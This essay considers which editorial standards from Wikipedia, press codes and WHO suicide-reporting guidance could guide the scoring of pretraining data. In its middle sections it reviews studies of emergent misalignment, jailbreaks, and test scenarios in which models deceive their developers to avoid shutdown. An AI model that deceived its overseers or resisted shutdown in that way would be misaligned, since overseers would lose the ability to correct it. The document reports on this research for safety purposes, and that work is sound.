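Anyone can change most articles, and anyone else can undo the change. If the two editors disagree, they argue on the article's talk page, which is public. If that fails, they can open a request for comment, which invites editors from the rest of the site to join the discussion. An uninvolved editor often closes it by summarising what the participants agreed. The aim is consensus, so the strength of the arguments should count for more than the number of people making them.

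Editors change the rules in the same way. In September 2022, one editor added "in reliable sources" to a sentence about due weight in the neutrality policy. Another removed it, arguing that the sentence was about how prominent a view is, which doesn't depend on "whether some editors call it reliable". They took the matter to the policy's talk page. The sentence now includes the phrase.

One of Wikipedia's five founding principles is that it has no firm rules. Editors know the practical version as "Ignore all rules", which lets them ignore a rule if it truly prevents them from improving the encyclopedia. According to Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines, the actual policies are the "behaviors practiced by most editors", and the written pages only describe them. A standard this open is hard to turn into a score.

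Neutrality is the main exception, because no consensus can override its "non-negotiable" principles. But editors still decide by consensus what counts as neutral in a given article. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger attacks this arrangement in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, arguing that a supposed consensus may represent a single controversial position, and that the need to enforce it suggests it is neither a consensus nor neutral. He has a point about enforcement, but any project that lets strangers rewrite each other's work needs some way to settle disputes.

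Editors may also support the same rule for different reasons. In a 2015 discussion on Wikipedia's medical disclaimer talk page, one editor defended a founding principle, saying its loss would undermine the neutrality of every article. Another was more worried about lawsuits. A third wanted to keep the policy but expected trouble defining "advice". The rule against medical advice was still in the style guide ten years later.

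### Inkblots, crisis lines and a kidnapping

The Rorschach test is a psychological test in which people describe what they see in ten inkblots. In 2009 a Canadian doctor, James Heilman, added all ten to the Wikipedia article about it. Many psychologists objected that people who had seen the blots and read about common answers could no longer take the test properly. The inkblots stayed in the article after defenders replied that the images were old enough to be out of copyright in many countries and that an encyclopedia article about pictures should show them.

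Wikipedia's policy "What Wikipedia is not" covers this kind of complaint. Some organisations require secrecy about certain information, but Wikipedia isn't a member of them and won't remove material because of their rules. That doesn't address the psychologists' strongest argument, which concerned damage to a tool that clinicians use on patients. Editors also kept depictions of Muhammad, which offend some Muslims. But the Wikipedia community does blacklist certain images and restrict the visibility of some articles, according to the site's help page on censorship.

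The rules on dangerous subjects are harder to apply to crisis lines. Editors have proposed adding helpline notices to articles related to suicide. Supporters can make the same case as for printing a helpline number in a news story. Opponents can cite the guideline against disclaimers and the ban on advice. They can also point out that most crisis lines serve a single country, and the medical style guide warns against country-specific information. In July 2025 the guide's section on suicide still did not provide for a notice.

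That outcome is consistent, but the rule has the least benefit here. A helpline number does not bias an account of suicide the way a warning label might bias an account of a disputed medicine. Editors can soften the effect without breaking any rule, for example by describing crisis lines in the section on prevention and linking to an article that lists them.

In the third case, Wikipedia did withhold information to protect a person. The Taliban kidnapped David Rohde, a reporter for The New York Times, in Afghanistan in November 2008. The newspaper kept the kidnapping quiet because it believed publicity would put him in more danger, and it persuaded other news organisations to do the same. Administrators repeatedly removed mentions of the kidnapping from Rohde's Wikipedia article and at times locked the page. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, helped coordinate this at the newspaper's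 request. The article reported the kidnapping after Rohde escaped in June 2009.

The editor who kept adding news of Rohde's kidnapping had the facts right. Administrators could remove it under the ordinary rule on sources, because hardly any outlet that Wikipedia considered reliable had published the story, but their real motive was to protect Rohde. They could not discuss this publicly on the talk page, as they usually would, without revealing the kidnapping. They had to improvise with a rule meant for something else, whereas Ofcom has a written rule for broadcasters about kidnappings.

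### An encyclopedia with an editor in charge

Encyclopaedia Britannica's central staff commission articles, often from specialists, and check them before publication. They can quickly settle a question like whether to show the Rorschach plates and apply the answer to every article, without having to get outside agreement or explain their decision publicly.

Wikipedia publishes most edits before anyone reviews them. Its policy on what Wikipedia is not says that inappropriate material may therefore be visible until someone notices and removes it. A web crawler that copies the page before then will keep that material. A developer who scores the copy can't assume that it passed any review, even if the live article has been clean for years.

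Central control has its own weakness, since anyone who wants something removed knows whom to pressure. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wikipedia's 25th birthday proves the power of free speech* describes how King George III had some anatomically correct drawings removed from an article on midwifery in Britannica's first edition. Those drawings might have been useful to a midwife. Wikipedia is harder to pressure in this way, though in the Rohde case a request to one influential person was enough to start the removals.

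### Is encyclopedic tone safe?

The calm, impersonal style of an encyclopedia rules out some dangerous kinds of framing, but a text written in that style can still be harmful. A writer who follows Wikipedia's rules can't glamorise a drug, urge readers to attack anyone or present suicide as a way out.

But the style does little to limit operational detail. For surgical procedures, the medical style guide recommends a "reader-neutral manner", perhaps with the passive voice. A paragraph on making a drug could follow that advice and still give the ingredients, quantities and temperatures. It might be more useful to a would-be manufacturer than a boastful forum post, because an encyclopedia editor would have removed the digressions and added references to the original papers. A rater model that screens for promotion or commands could easily classify it as neutral discussion.

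How much detail is too much also depends on who is reading. An outline of the chemistry may be useless to most people but give a trained chemist a good idea of where to start. Wikipedia's editors write for general readers, and its policies don't require them to consider the most capable ones.

Under the neutrality policy, an article should not state that genocide is evil, though it may report that a named person has called it the epitome of human evil. The absence of condemnation therefore doesn't show that the writer approves. A rater that penalizes this absence would score the article below a prevention leaflet that condemns freely, even if the leaflet contained more detail about methods.

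Readers can't judge an article's accuracy by its tone. According to Wikipedia's medical disclaimer, nonprofessionals wrote at least part of the overwhelming majority of its medical articles, and nobody guarantees that any statement is correct. If one of them misplaces the decimal point in a dose, the sentence will sound as authoritative as the correct version.

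## What a model learns from the way a document is framed

Editors care about framing because it affects the reader, but a model learns to predict every token in a document, including those an editor would have cut.

If a page says "Never do this" and then lists the steps, a model trained on it still learns to predict those steps after the warning, much as it would learn to predict them after "Do this". The model also learns what kind of writer produces such a page and in what circumstances, which could affect how it later treats a user who asks for help. So framing might change what a model knows, how it tends to behave, or both, and the evidence for these two effects differs a good deal.

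### Filtering out knowledge

The most thorough test of filtering for knowledge is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used related but fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for that biology. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any page in the corpus with fewer than two of those terms passed without further checks, which cleared about 92 percent of pages with very little computation. The rest could go to a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples to tell the worrying biology from the ordinary kind. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

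The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For their strongest filter, they skipped the classifier and dropped every page the word list had flagged, which filtered pages by subject regardless of framing.

The filtering worked well for its purpose. On questions that required rating each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also still lacked most of the removed knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

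But the filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it might when a model can search the web.

Later work has made filtering more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability by the same amount with less damage to other abilities, much as an editor might cut the method from a story and keep the rest. With the filter, the largest models needed 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same level of medical ability. They could still learn to respond as intended to medical questions, so a developer can train that behaviour even when the model lacks the medical knowledge.

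How long the ignorance lasts depends on how researchers measure it. In *DETER* (2026), a model trained on data filtered to remove medical content needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical research text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with the 300 million tokens in the biology experiment. But a model may get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and Casper's questions tested knowledge of particular facts.

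### Warnings around the same content

One might expect a warning to limit what the model learns from a dangerous passage that stays in the corpus. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this with code containing security flaws. He fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on several versions of the material and counted how often it then wrote flawed code.

| Training material | Outputs with flawed code |
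|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| References to flaws in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made hardly any difference. The model copied them too, so every output from the version trained with warnings included them in the training material's format. Enkhbayar concludes that the model learned what content tends to follow a warning, not that it should avoid that content.

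The sample was probably small. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which fits 30 outputs per version. If so, the warnings prevented two flawed outputs out of 30, and the apparent rise after reading prose alone could be chance. The gap between warned code and prose without code is much harder to explain by chance. Condemning the operational detail did not protect the model in this experiment the way leaving it out did.

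Labels that call a document untrue have a similar weakness. *Epistemic Goggles* (2026) fine-tuned models on documents marked as fictional at the beginning and end. The models then identified the claims as fictional only about 9 percent of the time. The figure rose to about 91 percent when the researchers dropped the labels and used a separate module to alter the training updates. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a model rated many documents as obviously machine-written but still adopted their claims when trained on them.

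These experiments all used fine-tuning, in which a narrow set of documents can dominate. In pretraining, many other pages usually contradict a false claim marked as fiction. There may be no pages that contradict working instructions, so there is less reason to expect the results on flawed code to improve in pretraining.

### Exposure to bad behaviour

Filtering has been less successful against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and Casper's team noticed the contrast with their own results and speculated about the cause. They suggested that knowledge such as a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. A propensity, or tendency to behave in a certain way, doesn't require such precision. For example, a model can put together an insult from ordinary words, but not a laboratory protocol. The team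 also suggested that a model might need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. Their speculation fits most of what follows.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The forum's share ranged from zero to 25 percent. As that share rose, the models wrote more toxic text but also became better at recognising toxicity.

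Li and colleagues then identified patterns of activity associated with toxicity in each model and steered the model away from them as it generated text. With this steering, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than models trained on none, although the benefit reversed when the share of 4chan text grew too large. The forum posts came with no condemnation or explanation, so responsible framing can't account for the benefit. Anyone who runs the model without steering gets more toxic output than they would from a model trained on no 4chan text.

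Maini and colleagues also changed the framing. They built up their training data in stages and measured how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests. To make the test harder, they first fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training even though the problems are harmless.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
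| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Those plus rewritten versions of less safe documents | 33.6% |
| The above plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The above plus essays on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning tags | about 8.4% |

Better framing may not explain all of the improvement, because each step also changed other things. In one of the printed examples, a web page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The rewrite changes the genre, the length and the facts as well as the moral perspective. The refusal dialogues also demonstrate the behaviour that the test measures.

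The tags allow a cleaner comparison because they don't change the wording of the unsafe passage. Adding them in pretraining worked much better than adding them only in later fine-tuning, after which about 30 percent of attacks still succeeded. But some of the benefit may come from a filter applied as the model writes, which discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a tag. In either case, the model learns from the tags to recognise unsafe text, which isn't quite the same as learning to disapprove of it.

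O'Brien and Casper's team ran its own attacks on several of the models from this project. The filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few examples could still get harmful answers out of them. The 8.4 percent figure is therefore not a success rate for attacks in general.

### When the context explains the behaviour

The clearest sign that framing affects behaviour comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the model was trained on a control dataset in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

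This is compatible with Enkhbayar's result, because he measured whether the model wrote flawed code, while Betley and colleagues were mainly concerned with how it behaved on other tasks. A warning or a classroom setting can fail to stop a model from learning to produce something and still affect what else it learns. For example, insecure code is evidence of a malicious assistant if it is given to an unsuspecting user, but of a helpful one if it is written for a security class.

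The protection may be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes tests of models trained on the teaching version, which almost never misbehaved in ordinary conversation. When the researchers added classroom wording like that of the training data to their questions, models based on GPT-4.1 misbehaved on some of them, but those based on the older GPT-4o mostly did not. So classroom framing in training may sometimes limit the bad behaviour to similar contexts instead of preventing it.

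Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. During training, the developer adds an instruction that explains the bad behaviour in the examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction explains the harmful answers, training on them changes the model's ordinary behaviour less. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour caused by three different datasets, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour in each.

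The instruction doesn't condemn anything. A second 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training gave better protection afterwards. Describing the behaviour accurately therefore seems to matter more than disapproving of it. This is somewhat like attribution in journalism, though a news story is very different from an instruction to a chatbot.

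In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried putting the explanation into documents used for midtraining, a stage late in pretraining or just after it when developers use a smaller, more carefully chosen set. The team invented a word for a research setting and generated documents in which AI systems gave dangerous advice in that setting. Researchers' notes in the documents explained that the same systems would behave properly anywhere else. The team then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice, with an instruction that placed the model in that research setting.

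Outside that setting, the model gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model given the same instruction but not the documents. Misbehaviour on other tests fell from 41 to 17 percent. This is evidence that commentary in a document can affect what a model learns from later training. But ordinary inoculation prompting worked better overall, and the results did not replicate reliably in a smaller and a larger model. Prompts that resembled the special setting also brought back some of the misbehaviour, even without the invented word.

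### Stories about well-behaved AI

A document can also influence a model's behaviour through the characters it describes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn to misbehave from reading about AI systems that misbehave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the material about AI. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the training text, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and the documents explained why.

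The test gave each model a scenario and two possible actions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers to avoid being shut down. The team had based the synthetic documents on the questions in the middle column and used none from the right-hand column.

| Material about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
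|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing the subject. The difference persisted after further training to make the models helpful and safe. With a prompt asking for that kind of behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text.

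These are large effects, but a model that picks the right action in a multiple-choice question may not take it in practice. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post from March 2026, tested this with the same kind of documents. The researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of these documents, and then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the good and bad stories still had the expected effects, though the differences were smaller.

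On more realistic tests, the advantage of the good stories disappeared. In conversations, models trained on either set behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the models carried out tasks on their own, the three did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both sets may simply have made questions of AI behaviour more salient to the model. If that is right, any improvement came from the subject of the documents rather than their framing.

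The post shows that a developer can't assume the 9 percent will carry over to a working product, but it doesn't refute Tice and colleagues. OpenAI left out safety training, which might have strengthened or weakened the effect, and added the documents late instead of throughout pretraining.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, suggest one reason. They trained models on documents about a fictional shipping business whose dispatchers followed a charter of fair rules instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the profitable one. When the two conflicted, one model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 percent.

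The two versions still discussed and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation. The model had learned the rules from the documents, but a few later examples largely determined whether it followed them. The documents also had less influence when they described a rule without showing anyone following it. A text that praises good conduct in general terms may therefore influence a model less than one that shows someone behaving well.

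### Experiments that change only the tone

Few studies keep the content fixed and vary only its presentation. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes a design that comes close. It rewrites a simple claim, such as where a musician was born, to sound authoritative, prestigious, widely accepted, emotional or sensational. It excludes moralizing versions because a moral judgment usually adds something to the claim. Condemnation would pose the same problem. "He died of an overdose" and "he died of a shameful overdose" differ in tone, but the second also makes a claim about him.

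*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared the effects of the same sentences when presented as the model's own replies, another person's thoughts, entries in the model's record of its own thoughts, and examples on a therapy worksheet. In the three models tested, the effect of the thought record was 6.4 to 8.2 points weaker than that of the replies. The same words can therefore affect a model differently depending on how the text presents them, which supports the idea that attribution matters. But the experiment used short passages in fine-tuning, and they concerned the model's beliefs about itself and others.

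None of these experiments tests editorial framing of suicide, drugs or terrorism in pretraining. For example, none compares a model trained on responsible reports of suicides with one trained on sensational reports of the same deaths, or a model trained on drug alerts with one trained on posts that glamorise the same pills. Applying the findings to such texts means extrapolating from experiments on insecure code, medical facts and stories about AI.

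A direct test would need at least three versions of the same reports. The first would keep the original detail and framing, the second would improve only the framing, and the third would improve the framing and remove the detail. WHO's advice to leave out the method changes both the information in a story and its emphasis, so without the second version researchers could not tell which change mattered. They would then pretrain a model on each version and check separately whether it could supply the missing detail and how it responded to someone in distress. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips for each of their models, so pretraining three would be expensive for a university, but a large developer could easily afford it.

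## Deciding which editorial rules carry over to training text

Editors write rules to protect readers. A developer who scores web pages is trying to prevent a different harm, the kind that comes from a model trained on those pages, and some good editorial rules do nothing to prevent it. No experiment has tested these rules in pretraining, so a developer has to judge each one by asking three questions:

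1. Can a rater see from the text alone whether the writer followed the rule?
2. Does the harm that the rule prevents have a counterpart in a trained model, or in what the model later tells people?
3. Would enforcing the rule remove knowledge that the model needs?

An editorial rule carries over if a rater can tell from the text whether the writer complied, the rule has a counterpart in a model, and enforcing it wouldn't remove needed knowledge. If a rater can't tell, the developer has to drop the rule or find something measurable that serves the same purpose. Raters can't check WHO's advice on approaching bereaved relatives, for example, because a considerate interview and an intrusive one can produce the same article. A rule with no counterpart in a model isn't worth enforcing, however easy it is to check. If enforcement would remove needed knowledge, the developer can narrow the rule or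 use the score for something milder than removing text.

| Rule | Can a rater see it? | Counterpart in a model? | Needed knowledge lost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the method or technique | Yes | Yes, a model can repeat it to anyone who asks | Little, if only detail that helps someone do harm counts | Carried over, as a separate score |
| Don't glamorise the act | Yes, from the whole text | Probably, in the tone of its answers | Little | Carried over, as framing |
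| Don't give a single cause for a suicide | Yes | Yes, it may explain suicide too simply | Little | Carried over, as framing |
| Don't spread myths | Only if the rater knows the facts | Yes, it may repeat them | Yes, if texts that correct myths go too | Changed: only myths presented as true count |
| Keep the story off the front page and don't repeat it | No | Yes, in how often it sees a document | No | Changed: becomes a limit on repeats in training |
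| List support services | Yes | Weak, since the details go out of date | Yes, many sound texts list none | Dropped |
| Tell stories of coping | Yes | Plausibly, in how it answers someone in distress | Yes, if every text had to include one | Changed: earns extra weight but isn't required |
| Play down a killer's name | Yes | Weak, since people who ask about an attack already know of it | Yes, including history and court cases | Dropped |
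| Don't pass on an attacker's messages uncritically | Yes | Yes, it may reproduce propaganda | Yes, if any quotation counts | Changed: only messages without attribution or context count |
| Avoid labels such as "drug abuser" | Yes | Yes, it may use them itself | Yes, including older medical research | Dropped: later training can set the model's own wording |
| Leave out the name of a drug linked to deaths | Yes | Weak, though an answer might arouse interest | Yes, drug alerts depend on it | Dropped |
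| Don't write instructions | Yes | Only for dangerous acts | Yes, from first aid to cooking | Changed: becomes part of the score for operational detail |

The answers about counterparts are the least certain. For example, a developer might reasonably worry that a chatbot could feed someone's admiration for a particular killer. That worry would be a better reason to apply the rule on names to the chatbot's answers than to the corpus, where the rule would remove historical information.

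### Withholding operational detail

A rater can identify operational detail without guessing the writer's intent, and a model that has learned the detail can pass it on. In an example from Mendu and colleagues, Qwen2, a safety-trained language model, answers a question about self-harm with usable suggestions. A model may also combine details from several pages, none of which reveals much alone. A press regulator can rule that the details in one article are excessive when taken together, but a score for a single document can't account for details spread across many.

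Detail needs its own score because a warning doesn't make it harmless, and a text with no detail can still glamorise. Mendu and colleagues put both the "romanticization of suicide methods" and instructions for substance abuse under their Toxic label, so a developer can't tell from the label which problem a page has. With separate scores, the developer could cut the detailed passage from a good news report and keep the rest. A post that glamorises the subject without giving detail would need different treatment, such as a lower weight.

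The score should depend on what the detail would help someone do. Safety information is full of chemical names and quantities, and a rater that reacts to those will mistake warnings for instructions to cause harm. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) checked 975 documents that had received the worst score, 5, from Maini and colleagues' safety classifier. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescored them, confirming 2.7 percent of the 5s and judging 61 percent of the documents benign. Typical false alarms included safety data sheets, which tell workers how to handle a chemical safely. Opus can be wrong too, but even a non-expert can see that a safety data sheet is meant to prevent accidents. Drug doses remain as hard for a rater to judge as they are for a publisher.

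### Avoiding glamour

Glamour is harder to judge than detail because it can depend on a whole text, but developers already ask language models to make a similar judgment. Minder and colleagues had a model write short comments on training documents and instructed it to decide whether each text endorses, normalises or gives instructions for a harm, or merely depicts, discusses or reports it. The model had to acknowledge a subject such as self-harm in both cases, and its judgment of the framing affected the tone of the comment. This approach separates subject from framing, unlike the 0–5 safety rubric.

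A model trained on many posts about how stylish an overdose is might show some of that attitude in a conversation with someone in crisis. That is a guess, but acting on it would remove little of value, because posts that glamorise a drug seldom contain useful facts that appear nowhere else. Literature is the main exception. Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* might score badly, and a model that was never trained on it would know less about European literature. It would be better to give such a work a lower weight than to delete it.

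A rule against glamorising crime shouldn't become a requirement to condemn it. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) includes safety rules for film production that allow scenes of fraud or money laundering, provided the film doesn't glamorise the crimes and the criminals are "properly punished". The first condition would work for a training corpus, but the second would count against every accurate account of a fraud that nobody prosecuted.

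### Prominence and repetition

Corpus builders usually keep only the plain text of a web page, so a rater can't tell whether a story led the front page. The headline often survives and shows what the writer chose to stress. But a model trains on the whole story, so putting a detail further down does little to hide it from the model.

The nearest counterpart to prominence is how often a document appears in training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the developers removed duplicates and near-duplicates to reduce the risk of the model memorising them. Other developers repeat documents on purpose. Dolma 3, the training mix from which Minder and colleagues took their text, repeats higher-quality documents two to seven times. A clear, well-organised account of a dangerous method could score well on quality and be repeated several times. To apply the editors' rule, a developer could limit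 repeats for any document that scores high on operational detail or glamour.

Removing duplicates catches a news agency's story copied across a hundred newspaper sites, but not a hundred different articles about the same death. Those articles are closer to the repeated coverage that preceded a rise in suicides in the Austrian newspaper study.

### Crisis-line notices

A helpline number may matter a great deal to a reader in distress, and it is one of the easiest features for a rater to find. But a website can put the same notice at the bottom of every page, including pages that glamorise suicide, and a rubric that rewards the notice would raise all their scores. A small classifier trained on those scores might then learn to detect little besides the footer. Encyclopedia articles would score worse because they follow a different rule and don't normally carry such notices.

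Training on notices might still do some good. In Enkhbayar's experiment the model copied the warnings in its training data, so a model might also learn to add a helpline number after text about suicide. But WHO tells publishers to check contact details regularly, and a developer can't easily do that for a number a model memorised two years ago. The model might also give a British number to someone in Brazil. Having the chatbot look up a current local service would be more reliable.

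These points don't justify removing notices from documents. An article that explains what happens when someone calls a crisis line also deserves credit, because that information stays useful after the phone number changes.

Automatic rewriting can produce boilerplate too. Maini and colleagues told their rewriting model to explain why each sensitive idea was sensitive, either before or after presenting it. A model trained on 100 billion tokens of this rewritten text may learn caution, but it may also learn to repeat a formula.

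### What editors can take for granted

An editor usually knows roughly who will read a piece, but a developer doesn't know whether a model's next user will be a nurse or someone planning an attack. An organisation that knows its audience can write much more specific rules. The collection that contains the film rules also has rules for language lessons, which forbid any discussion of self-harm "under any circumstances". That may suit a vocabulary exercise, but a general corpus filtered that way would lose every prevention leaflet. WHO objects to reprinting suicide notes partly because it gives them a new audience, and a web crawl does the same for every document it collects.

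An editor also decides before publication, and can wait for confirmation or ask the reporter to rewrite a paragraph. By the time a page reaches a corpus, readers have already seen it, and its danger may have passed, as it did with news of David Rohde's kidnapping once he had escaped. But mistakes are harder for a developer to correct later, because nobody can simply delete a passage from a trained model the way a newspaper can change its website within minutes.

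Editors judge one item at a time, so a mistake often affects only one story, whereas a filter repeats its mistake on every page of the same kind. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that a word list used in building C4 flagged 76.8 percent of those about transgender people and 48.5 percent of those about cisgender people. However, a developer working in bulk can check how many other documents contain the same information. Losing one explainer about overdoses matters little if thousands remain, but losing all of them could leave the model unable to answer a worried parent's questions. It is therefore best to consider whole kinds of text, rather than single documents, when asking whether people need the information.

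Newspapers also have an editor who must answer for a decision, to IPSO if necessary. For a corpus, the people who wrote the rubric, those who chose the rater model and those who set the cut-off share responsibility, and the author of a deleted page never hears about it. Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a "Data Safety Report Card" showing the distribution of safety scores and the frequency of harmful phrases. This would help outsiders compare datasets, but it would give only totals, without the reasons for decisions. A developer could come closer to an editor's accountability by naming a person to approve the rubric and record the reason for each exception.

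### The case against borrowing

A sceptic could accept everything editors believe about readers and still reject their rules for training data. A model can't read a report during a suicidal crisis and imitate it. It may also need examples of people encouraging or glamorising harm to recognise them later. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that harmful data in pretraining sometimes improves a system's safety and sometimes worsens it. Maini and colleagues found that removing such data backfired.

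Minder and colleagues also tested a variation of their method, and the result supports the sceptic. Their original method inserts first-person comments expressing the values they wanted the model to have. They added these comments to every document that scored 3 or more on the safety scale and to an equal amount of harmless text, together about 10 percent of all documents. In the variation, the model still read the harmful documents and learned to write the comments, but it no longer learned to predict the documents. It then followed the team's written values little better than a model trained without comments. The model was small, with 1.7 billion parameters, but the result suggests that learning to predict the harmful text contributed to the comments' benefit.

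These are good reasons not to delete everything that breaks a rule, but weaker reasons not to score it, because a developer can use the score to decide which documents to tag, rewrite, comment on or show less often. In the main experiment by Minder and colleagues, for example, every 3-billion-parameter version trained with comments resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) better than a version trained with the harmful documents filtered out.

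Using the score this way also made false alarms less harmful. When Opus rechecked a sample of documents that the classifier had scored 4, it lowered the scores of 98 percent of them. A filter with a cut-off of 3 would have removed them all, but here an overrated document only gained a comment, averaging 53 tokens.

The timing of the treatment matters too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when a model first sees rewritten documents, refusals and warning tags. Minder and colleagues found that adding the comments only near the end of pretraining was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, but did little for the model's choices in moral dilemmas. Even comments added from the start reduced risky choices in those dilemmas only when later training used answers in the same style. A developer who copied the comments but not the later training might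 therefore not see that reduction.

Tags and comments also leave dangerous knowledge in the model, so this reply to the sceptic is much stronger for glamorising text than for operational detail. A model may need to read glamorising posts to recognise one, but it can recognise a request for weapon-building instructions without knowing how to build the weapon. Rathi and Radford's experiment with medical text suggests that developers can remove such knowledge and keep the ability to recognise requests for it. Removal is still the better choice for the most dangerous technical detail.

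### Who has borrowed editorial rules

No dataset builder or laboratory appears to have said publicly that it based a pretraining score on a press code, the WHO guide or an encyclopedia's policies. Cost may be one reason. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments on pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback, so few teams could afford to test a dozen editorial rules separately.

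Some developers have nevertheless arrived at similar distinctions. *DataMan* (2025), which describes a system for rating pretraining documents, lists "informed articles on sensitive topics" under its high rating for sensitivity. Minder and colleagues distinguish endorsing harm from reporting it, a distinction any news editor would recognize, but they credit the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models as the source of their written values.

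Tools that check what people and chatbots write offer closer parallels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a safety classifier and gives example rules that count crisis support and journalism about war and terrorism as harmless. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a small classifier that checks a chatbot's answers for encouragement of suicide and for instructions. These checks roughly match WHO's rules on glamorizing suicide and describing methods, but they apply to a model's output instead of a newspaper's.

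The clearest explicit borrowing of an editorial standard is in a content moderation policy that language models apply to teenagers' posts. *Part 1* of a newsletter series on writing such policies explains that education about suicide always stayed up if it followed "safe messaging", guidance on how to communicate about suicide without adding to the risk. The policy for 13- to 15-year-olds put this education in Zone 4, "Always Keep", but put teenagers' attempts to counsel a peer in crisis in Zone 1. When the writers drew up a policy for ages 13 to 17, they reconsidered every category and moved some, but left suicide education where it was. They could make such fine distinctions partly because they knew the ages of the people they were writing for.

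## Writing the rules as scored items

An editor who tells a reporter not to glamorise a suicide can assume they both know roughly what that means. A rater needs the rule in writing, with a description of what earns each score. Suicide-prevention researchers have already written rules this way for scoring news articles, and their results show which rules are easy to score and which aren't.

### From advice to levels

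After clusters of youth suicides, Santa Clara County in northern California began working with local media on their coverage of suicide, but its staff had no standard way to measure progress. With Stanford researchers, they turned American advice on suicide reporting into a rating scale, which Chloe Sorensen and colleagues described in 2022 in *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)*.

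TEMPOS has ten criteria, such as how an article describes the method, whether its language is sensational and whether it lists sources of help. A rater scores each criterion 2 if the article follows the advice fully, 1 if partly and 0 if it doesn't. Many earlier studies had recorded only whether a feature was present, so an article that mentioned the method in passing counted the same as one that described it graphically. The total is the points scored as a percentage of the points possible, and each criterion marked "not applicable" lowers the points possible by two.

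Each level of each criterion has a written definition, which makes thirty in all. The full scale, Stanford's *Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide*, defines the levels for suicide notes roughly as follows:

| Rating | What the article does |
|---|---|
| 2 | Doesn't mention a note, or says that nobody found one |
| 1 | Reports that there was a note but gives none of its content |
| 0 | Shares content from the note |
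| Not applicable | Isn't about a particular person's suicide |

A rater can apply this definition without judging whether the article is tasteful, because they only have to look for a note and for words taken from it.

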